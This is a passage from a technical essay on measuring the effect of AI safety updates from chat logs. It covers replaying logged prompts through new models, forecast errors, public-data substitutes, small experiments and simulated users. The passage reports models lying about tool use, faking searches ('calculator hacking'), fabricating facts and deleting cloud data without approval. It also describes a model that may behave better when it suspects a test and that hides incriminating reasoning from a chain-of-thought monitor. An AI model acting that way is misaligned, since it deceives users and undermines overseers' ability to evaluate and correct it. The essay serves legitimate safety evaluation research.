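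Even a suitable control can fail to show a serious bias. Suppose a control outcome is 1.5 times as common in severe conversations as in others. In the earlier example, the share of severe conversations fell from 50% to 14%, which reduced undesired responses by 65%. The same shift would reduce the control outcome by only 14%, which could look like no change in a small sample. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn of this problem and add that two biases can cancel out. For example, users' conversations might become more severe just as a looser detector starts to flag more harmless ones.

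Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what counts as no change. The developer could work out how much the control would move if the bias were large enough to matter, then check whether the data rule out a movement of that size. Bots and colleagues also describe methods that use many controls (37 in one early example and 67 in another) to estimate how much bias a study typically has. These methods assume that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. This assumption could be wrong for chat logs if distressed users respond differently to news and product changes.

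*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* uses a related method, comparing users of the same version who benefit from an update by different amounts. For example, if an update improves coding a lot and writing only a little, people who mostly write code benefit more. The comparison keeps events that affected everyone from being mistaken for effects of the update. On artificial data, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect before a correction for measurement error. A safety team could compare topics that improved by different amounts, but it would have to assume that nothing else affected those topics differently.

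### Later figures and user outcomes

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update from May 2026. The update helps ChatGPT notice danger that builds up gradually, partly through "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk cases. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that covered several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

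These figures come from internal tests that simulate high-risk situations, and the announcement gives no equivalent for production traffic. They cannot be compared directly with the 65% to 80% from October. A 50% improvement in safe responses could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would reduce the other responses by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three-quarters.

With safety summaries, the response in one conversation may now depend on what the user wrote in another, so a developer testing such an update through a staged release would have to give it to whole accounts. If the same person had the update in only some conversations, the comparison would mix the conditions with and without the update.

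Neither announcement includes data on whether fewer users hurt themselves, or whether more recovered from a delusion or spent time with other people. Researchers could ask users directly or obtain medical records, but the people they need to study are hard to find. By OpenAI's estimate, a random survey of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 who had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week. To study enough of them, researchers would probably have to use OpenAI's detector to select people, and the detector would have to stay the same throughout the study.

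## OpenAI's deployment simulation: replaying logged prompts through a new model

A developer can take a logged conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the old model and the new one each write the next response, without either response affecting the other. A doctor can't make this comparison, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated at once. Some trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but the first may change the patient before the second begins.

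This procedure, called replay, supplies both potential outcomes for the next response. In the invented population where the optional filter does nothing, reckless users account for 25% of the filtered conversations and 50% of the rest, so the filter seems to reduce the rate of harmful responses in the log by 1 percentage point. If the developer replays every conversation twice, once with the filter and once without it, reckless users account for 37.5% of both sets. The harm rate is 2.5% in both, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The log still doesn't record who is reckless, but the estimate doesn't require this because each conversation is compared with itself.

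Replay also restores overlap. After a developer updates its default model, as OpenAI did in October 2025, it can have the old version respond to later conversations if it can still run that version.

### How the method works

OpenAI uses replay to predict how a model will behave before releasing it, and calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

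1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, including any earlier exchanges, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
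4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing the result of a search.

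The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It produced the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

### Successes and failures

OpenAI also compares models on hard prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, making 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27, replay was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

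Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model passed all the hard prompts on that topic, so the prompts predicted no change for any release, and Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as a miss. These misses show that the hard prompts detect changes in extremism poorly, but not that they predict changes in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 cases out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7.

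Replay also predicts how often a misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

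That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

In the team's own test, too, replay was not clearly better than assuming no change. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which gives most weight to common misbehaviours, was slightly worse. The table shows five of the categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

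| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as replay had predicted. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, also became three times as common, but replay had predicted that it would nearly disappear. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

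Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories, because they were selected for changing that much. A developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change that much.

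Replay predicted the outcomes more closely than the estimates from hard prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. The team does not treat this result as confirmed, because it corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. It also found that it had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made replay look worse, and the paper reports the results before and after them.

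Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automatic search of replayed responses would have found it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew about the problem when it ran the search.

### Changed prompts and an imperfect environment

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Let r(new) be the new model's real rate, r(new→new) its rate when it replays its own conversations, and r(new→old) its rate when it replays the old model's. Then

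$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})}=\underbrace{\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}}_{\text{environment error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}}_{\text{prompt error}}$$

The two errors can partly cancel, but the largest forecast errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replays with different software from the real product, a mismatch it has since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today may return different results than it did when the user wrote the message.

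The small prompt error is encouraging, but it comes from comparing successive models that people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show how well replay would work for a model that can do something quite new.

Prompts also change while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although the biggest changes happened between models. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. Replaying the same prompts through both models keeps this variation out of the comparison, and using recent prompts probably improves the forecasts.

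Replay can forecast a rate wrongly and still estimate the model's effect correctly. Of the 13 large changes, replay wrongly forecast only one, sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replayed rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. In the next comparison, with GPT-5.4, the published replay rate for GPT-5.2 is 100.3. Users may have begun to ask for more sexual content, in which case GPT-5.2 could have had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 on the same prompts even as the real rate rose. But OpenAI may also have changed its replay software between the two runs, and the published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

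### Simulation bias

Replay removes the confounding bias caused by differences between prompts but introduces simulation bias, which is the gap between the effect that replay would show with unlimited replays and the true effect in real use. For example, if the replay software makes a model search the web less often than it does in the product, running more replays will not remove the resulting bias.

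Suppose that replays give a rate of 20 bad responses per 100,000 for the old model and 10 for the new one, so the rate appears to have halved. Suppose also that each rate may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. The real rates could then be 30 and 6.7, a fall of 78%, or 13.3 and 15, a rise of 12.5%. In general, if the replayed rates are e_old and e_new times the real ones, then

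$$\frac{\text{replayed rate, new}}{\text{replayed rate, old}}=\frac{\text{real rate, new}}{\text{real rate, old}}\times\frac{e_{new}}{e_{old}}$$

When each error can be as large as a factor of 1.5, their ratio can be as large as 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Identical errors cancel completely, however large they are, and similar errors mostly cancel. The table shows the estimated change in the rate, with a 95% margin for sampling error in every column.

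| Replays per model | No simulation bias | Errors within a factor of 1.2 of each other | Unrelated errors of up to 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −77% to +7% | −80% to +28% | −90% to +140% |
| 1 million | −61% to −36% | −67% to −24% | −83% to +43% |
| 100 million | −51% to −49% | −59% to −39% | −78% to +15% |
| Unlimited | −50% | −58% to −40% | −78% to +12.5% |

The last row gives the ignorance intervals. The limit of 1.5 is fairly optimistic about replay's accuracy, because it was the median error in OpenAI's test, so half of the forecasts were further off.

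In practice, the errors for the two models seem to be partly shared. For harassment, the replayed rate was too low by a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Because both errors went the same way, the predicted change was wrong by a factor of only 1.17. If they had gone opposite ways, it would have been wrong by a factor of 2.6. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content for which the paper gives both replayed rates, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4's rate and about 1.25 for the change from GPT-5.2. Assuming no change would have given a median error of about 1.35, so replaying the prompts predicted the change only slightly better.

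A developer can measure part of the simulation bias before the release, which it can't do for hidden confounding. It can replay the old model's logged conversations through the old model and compare the resulting rate with the rate in the log.

OpenAI replayed logged prompts for its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. OpenAI then compared a replay through GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the new series, with a replay through GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel out.

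The comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. If the two models' replayed rates were each wrong by a factor of 1.2, in opposite directions, their ratio would be off by a factor of 1.44, which is just enough to cancel a 40% rise. The prediction therefore depends on the two rates having mostly the same error. OpenAI also tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. With ten categories, that could produce about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

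OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its replay software too much. The blind test on GPT-5.4 therefore remains the best evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

### When the two models' errors differ

Some errors affect one model more than the other. Before replaying a conversation, OpenAI removes details that could identify the user. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that removing these details made some responses look like fabrications when they were not, and that it affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. The predicted increase in fabricated facts may therefore be partly an artefact of the removal.

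Coding agents are much harder to replay realistically because they run commands, edit files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of employees using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

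There is also some direct evidence about the accuracy of the predicted rates, which realistic records do not guarantee. Replays of internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

The next replay had the opposite result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks through both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. The 95% interval for this fall is roughly 30% to 69%, which accounts only for sampling error and assumes the two sets of flags are independent.

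Astra's written reasoning also mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay would exaggerate Astra's improvement. But at Sol's rate of serious flags, those roughly 5,200 tasks would have produced only about seven. Even if suspicion had prevented all seven, it would explain less than a fifth of the gap of 39, unless those tasks were unusually risky. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had 57% fewer flags. Neither calculation accounts for cases where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

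The monitor is a bigger worry because it detects misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only half of Astra's, the true counts would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra, and the improvement would almost vanish. That assumption is extreme, and Astra also did much better in tests based on its actions, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But replaying more tasks would not show how much of the improvement is real.

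This problem arose after the method was developed. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model classifying conversations labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. The figure for conventional safety and ability tests was at least 98.9%. One of the main reasons for using real prompts was to avoid the distortion that occurs when a model recognises a test.

### Later turns, missing users and harm outside the chat

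Replay stops after one response. In Kireyev's data, most users who continued after a refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. A stricter model could therefore produce fewer bad first responses but comply on the third attempt, which replay would miss. OpenAI found in early experiments that replaying several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts, but those forecasts only cover how often the model responds badly. To study what users do next, a developer needs real people or simulated users.

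The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. The old model might let conversations about self-harm get worse over ten exchanges, while the new one would calm them by the third. Replay would then understate the new model's benefit, because it would have to answer many messages that users would never have written if they had been talking to it from the start.

Jailbreaks push the estimate in the opposite direction. Users developed the logged jailbreaks against the old model, and some will fail against any other model. After the release, users will look for new ones, so a replay can make the new model seem safer than it will be a month later.

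Hidden differences between people are also a problem here because the log does not include everyone. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone with a dangerous request might well prefer a Temporary Chat. Replay gives a fair comparison of two models on the conversations it uses, but the effect could differ on the rest.

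OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 covered the model without the other safeguards around it. If a separate filter already blocks most of the bad responses that a new model avoids, users will see less improvement than the replay suggests.

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for such rare harms. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could replay risky prompts more often and correct the estimates for this oversampling, but that would not reveal harms that the logged prompts never trigger.

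A developer can compare the logged and replayed responses to a person in distress, but can observe only what that person did after the logged one, because no user acts on a replayed response. Half of the potential outcomes for real-world harm are therefore still missing.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private logs can replay WildChat conversations instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with real ChatGPT rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's recent conversations. The team's WildChat-based predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

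In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a wider version of the test for OpenAI, with five models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A predicted rate of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The predictions are precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but far too imprecise to show whether a safety measure cut harm by half.

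GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as it did in real use. This is surprising because WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before this behaviour existed. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations also had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

The substitute performs worst for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. Errors in the six categories closest to such work, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Outsiders also seldom see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

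A public log lets researchers compare models from different companies, which private logs do not. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the WildChat and Petri rankings almost matched. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. WildChat may capture something that also matters in high-stakes situations, or both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up.

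They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may be biased towards other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

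## Small randomised tests and simulated users as additions to logs

A developer who can randomise even a few thousand conversations can measure the bias in the log instead of assuming limits on it. If D_log is the log estimate and D_exp is the estimate from an experiment on the same population in the same period, the estimated bias is

$$\hat b=D_{log}-D_{exp}$$

This is how we know that the log estimate for the Windows feature was off by 11 points.

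In the invented population where the optional filter does nothing, the log still shows a fall of 1 percentage point. Suppose the developer turns the filter on or off at random in another 7,600 conversations, 3,800 each way, and finds an effect of zero with a 95% margin of 0.7 points. The estimated bias of the log result is then −1 point, with an interval from −1.7 to −0.3. A longer log would barely narrow that interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the experiment.

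Subtracting the estimated bias from the log estimate gives back the experimental estimate. The estimated bias is therefore useful only for conversations the experiment did not cover, such as next month's or those of another group of users.

Suppose next month's log shows a fall of 1.6 points. If the bias is still −1, the effect is −0.6 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.1. If the bias may have changed by up to 0.3 points in either direction, the interval runs from −1.6 to 0.4. With unlimited data from both sources, that interval would shrink to between −0.9 and −0.3. This ignorance interval is 0.6 points wide, compared with 3 points when the analyst had to assume a bias of up to ±1.5.

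### Carrying the bias to other users, periods and outcomes

The bias stays the same only if people keep choosing the filter for the same reasons. If the developer moved the setting from a buried menu to the sign-up page, less cautious users would probably start turning it on, and last month's bias would no longer apply.

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, let the bias vary with the recorded variables. They estimate the effect for each kind of user from the log, then use the experiment to fit a correction. In their main version, the correction is a weighted sum of the recorded variables. The log must cover every kind of user in the experiment, but the experiment can leave out some users in the log. For example, if the bias is −0.4 points for new accounts and −1 for accounts a year old, a straight line through those values gives −1.6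 for accounts two years old.

If no account in the experiment is older than a year, the data provide no way to check that last figure. Kallus and colleagues reply that the usual analysis assumes zero bias for everyone, which is a special case of their straight line and so a stronger assumption. They are right, but a line that fits young accounts can still make the estimate for old accounts worse than leaving it uncorrected.

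A short experiment cannot measure what happens to users a year later, so a developer may also want to use the bias measured on one outcome to correct the estimate for another. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) addresses this problem using data on class size. In Project STAR, a randomised experiment, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.181, but the data had no eighth-grade scores. In New York's school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth grade, perhaps because schools put struggling pupils in small classes.

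If the bias were the same size in both grades, it would be −0.087 − 0.181 = −0.268, and the corrected eighth-grade effect would be about +0.085. Athey and colleagues also get a positive effect using a more flexible correction, based on where each pupil's third-grade score would rank in the experiment. They have to assume that the same hidden factors bias the third-grade and eighth-grade comparisons, and that New York pupils would respond to small classes as similar pupils in the experiment did. The data cannot show whether the 0.268 gap comes from confounding or from a difference between the two populations.

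Advertising gives some evidence of how well experimental results generalise. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on experiments to predict the effects of advertising campaigns that had no control group. In the April 2026 version, which uses 2,226 experiments at Meta, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar among campaigns left out of training. For new advertisers the figure was 72%. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the model predicted travel campaigns from those in other industries, and by 21 points when it predicted one year's campaigns from those in other years.

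When trained on only 50 experiments, the model explained 37% of the variation. Few developers will have run even 50 experiments on safety measures, and a new jailbreak can change users' behaviour much faster than advertising changes from year to year. A bias measured once is therefore better treated as the centre of an assumed range than as a constant.

### A lower limit on hidden confounding

An experiment can also show that an analyst's assumed limit on hidden confounding is too small. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses the sensitivity parameter Λ from the section on refusals, which limits how far hidden factors can shift the odds of treatment. The method increases Λ from 1 until the interval from the observational data becomes compatible with the trial's result. This value of Λ is a lower limit on the true strength of the confounding.

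In the earlier refusal example, the estimate from the log was that refusals reduced continuation by 10 points. Suppose an experiment on similar users estimated no effect, with a 95% interval from −3 to 3. The log's interval first reaches −3 when Λ is about 1.23, so the confounding must be at least that strong. An analyst who had assumed that Λ was at most 1.1 would learn that this limit was too low. A larger experiment with the same estimate would raise the minimum Λ from 1.23 to 1.33.

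De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied this to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in both a randomised trial and an observational study. The therapy appeared to protect women against heart disease and stroke in the observational study but to raise their risk in the trial. Later work traced much of this difference to how long the women had already been taking hormones. The table compares the confounding needed to explain away the observational result with the lower limit on confounding from the trial.

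| Outcome and group | Λ needed to explain away the result | Lower limit on Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no previous hormone use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no previous hormone use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

The method flags a study as too confounded to trust when the lower limit is the larger number. It flags three of the four and clears the one on heart disease among women who had not used hormones before, which matches epidemiologists' conclusions. But clearing that one depends on the difference between 1.009 and 1.017.

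The method gives a lower limit on Λ but no upper limit. If a hidden factor changes the odds of treatment a lot but has little to do with the outcome, the lower limit will be far below the true Λ. The method also doesn't detect biases that cancel out on average, or any confounding among users unlike those in the trial. If the treatment works differently in the two populations, the method will count the difference as confounding.

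### Combining an experiment, a simulator and a log

Replaying logged prompts shows what a new model would have written, but not how people would have reacted. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, May 2026) proposes using a simulator to replay prompts through each model, and adding a small randomised experiment to measure how people's outcomes depend on the reply they get.

Suppose users ask how to stop taking a medicine, and a model either gives instructions or refers them to a doctor. The new model refers 80% of them and the old one 30%. Half of the users are cautious and half are reckless. After getting instructions, 4% of cautious users and 12% of reckless ones come to harm. After a referral, 2% and 8% do. The average harm rate across all users is therefore 8% after instructions and 5% after a referral. This gives the new model a harm rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6% and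 the old one 7.1%, so the true effect of the new model on the harm rate is −1.5 percentage points.

Now suppose users choose their own model, and the new one attracts 80% of the cautious users and 20% of the reckless ones.

| Method | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Compare the two models' users in the log | −5.6 |
| Replay the prompts, and take harm rates for each kind of reply from the log | −2.6 |
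| Replay the prompts, and take harm rates for each kind of reply from the experiment | −1.5 |

Replay removes much of the error, but not all. In the log, most people who got a referral were cautious users of the new model, so referrals look safer than they are.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove a general version of the last row. Let x be the prompt and other recorded context, a the model, m the reply and Y the outcome. Then the average outcome that model a would produce in context x is

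$$q(x,a)=\sum_m p_{sim}(m\mid x,a)\;E[Y\mid x,m,\text{experiment}]$$

The first factor is how often the model writes reply m in the simulator, and the second is the average outcome after that reply in the experiment. Randomisation makes users' hidden traits independent of which model they get, and the model receives only x, so those traits cannot affect its reply except through x. The people who receive a given reply to a given prompt are therefore a typical mix of everyone who sends that prompt, and their average outcome measures the effect of the reply. This argument does not use the log, which can only reduce estimation error.

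An ordinary experiment would also give the right answer here, so the simulator's advantage is precision. With 4,000 users per model, a direct comparison of the two groups' harm rates has a standard error of 0.55 points. The combined method pools users who received the same kind of reply from either model, and its standard error is 0.28 points if the simulator's reply rates are exact. A direct comparison would need almost four times as many users to match that.

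The gain depends on several assumptions. The simulator must reproduce the real product, which OpenAI's replays did only approximately. The model must affect users only through its reply, so a model that drives people away by being slower would violate this assumption. The experiment must have the same mix of prompts as the population of interest, and its scored replies must include ones like those the simulator produces.

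The most serious restriction for chat services is that the proof covers only single replies. In a longer conversation, what the user writes next depends on traits that the log doesn't record, and the model's later replies depend on what the user writes. Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that their assumption generally fails in that case. Many of the harms targeted by OpenAI's mental health updates build up over many exchanges.

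### How much the log helped

Jin and Syrgkanis tested whether the optional log helps by comparing six ways of predicting outcomes. These included using only the experiment, using only the log, and pooling the two with a weight chosen by checking predictions against held-out experimental results. The main measure was regret, which is how far the recommended model scored, on average, below the best available model for each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

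In the semi-synthetic test, the articles and summaries were real but a formula generated the outcomes, so the right answers were known. Pooling had the lowest regret in 12 of 24 settings. With 20,000 log records and 20 experimental ones, it had the lowest regret at all six levels of confounding. With 100 experimental records, using the experiment alone had the lowest regret at five of the six.

A longer log sometimes made the log-based methods worse. With 100 experimental records and 2,000 log records, a method that used the log beat the experiment-only method at every level of confounding. With 20,000 log records, the experiment-only method did better at five of the six levels. Its own results were the same in both cases, so the log-based methods must have become worse, by about 0.002 to 0.003. The change is small and may be partly chance, but it is also what we would expect if more data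 made the methods converge on a biased estimate.

The summarisation test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems. A language model judged the summaries. Jin and Syrgkanis created the confounding by having four types of reader with different tastes choose different systems. Pooling again did best overall, with regret on average 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone. With 2,000 log records, increasing the experimental records from 20 to 200 reduced regret for the experiment alone from 0.0170 to 0.0121, slightly below the 0.0128 for the log alone.

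These gaps between methods are hard to interpret. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet with 20 experimental records its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with a short log and 0.0140 in the runs with a long one. If that difference is due to chance, chance can produce gaps as large as many of those between methods. Regret can also be low when a biased log distorts the estimates, because an analyst can pick the best model while badly misjudging how much better it is.

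In the coding test, the models' answers were proposed fixes for real software faults. Jin and Syrgkanis varied how much the outcome depended on whether a fix worked, rather than on its size and focus. One method built a compact description of each fix from data about its size and focus, then learned from the experiment how that description related to the outcome. The method's regret was 0.004 lower than the best log-based method's when success carried no weight in the outcome, but 0.042 higher when success had its full weight, because the description had left out most of what determined whether a fix worked. A safety team could make the same mistake by building its description of replies from users' ratings, since Sharma and colleagues found that people often approve of conversations that may distort their judgement.

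Neither test used logs from real users choosing between models, and neither involved harm. An experiment with 20 or 200 records would almost certainly contain no cases of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

### Simulated users who change with the treatment

A cheaper option is to simulate the users with a language model. The developer gives the model a short description of a person, such as "a 30-year-old man", has it talk to each version of the chatbot, and asks it how the conversation went. This looks like a perfectly controlled experiment because each simulated person talks to both versions.

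Lin, Yun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* (May 2026) that an experiment on simulated users is closer to an observational study. A short description of a user leaves most of the person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from everything in the conversation, including the treatment. In a test comparing two health coaches, the model may imitate a serious athlete if the coach talks about exercise in technical terms, and someone less active if the coach talks in general terms. A real person's fitness at the start of the conversation would not depend on the coach.

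This happens because the model learned from text in which people's traits and circumstances are correlated. The risk seems especially high for safety measures. Real people whose requests are refused are more likely to have asked for something dangerous, so a model given a refusal may start to imitate someone with worse intentions. The developer could then conclude that refusals make users more persistent.

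To separate the true effect from this drift, let μ(a, a′) be the average outcome under treatment a for the kind of people the model imitates when it sees treatment a′. The simulated experiment reports μ(1,1) − μ(0,0), which changes the treatment and the people together. Lin and colleagues show that the bias is

$$b=\tfrac12\bigl[\mu(1,1)-\mu(1,0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\mu(0,1)-\mu(0,0)\bigr]$$

Within each bracket, the treatment is the same and only the people differ. The same formula applies to a log in which half of the conversations had the filter.

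For example, suppose a model imitates cautious users 70% of the time when the chatbot has a new warning and 40% of the time when it doesn't, and imitates reckless users the rest of the time. Harm affects 1% of cautious users either way, and the warning reduces the rate among reckless users from 5% to 4%. The simulated harm rate is 1.9% with the warning and 3.4% without it, an apparent effect of −1.5 percentage points. The first bracket is 1.9 − 2.8 = −0.9 and the second is 2.2 − 3.4 = −1.2. The bias is their average, −1.05 points, so the true effect is −0.45 points.

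### Detecting and reducing the drift

Lin and colleagues used negative controls to check for drift, asking the simulated users about things such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the model is simulating different people in each.

The study tested six language models in three settings. In one, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In the other two, a chatbot gave a positive or negative recommendation for a book or a film, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. For five of the models, each setting had 100 descriptions, with 30 trials per description in each condition. The sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, had only 10 descriptions and five trials.

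Before any correction, most models' answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions. The two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, showed very little difference in the film setting. Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring what sort of person would be in a given conversation. If so, using more capable models will not by itself solve the problem of drift.

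Their measure of drift averages above zero in small samples even when there is no drift. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer shares in the two conditions. If a simulated person answers a yes/no question each way half the time, regardless of the treatment, the measure will still average about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition and 0.25 with five. Some of the controls are also doubtful. Reading about border security could change a real person's view of how urgent terrorism is, so a difference on that question doesn't prove drift, as a difference in race would.

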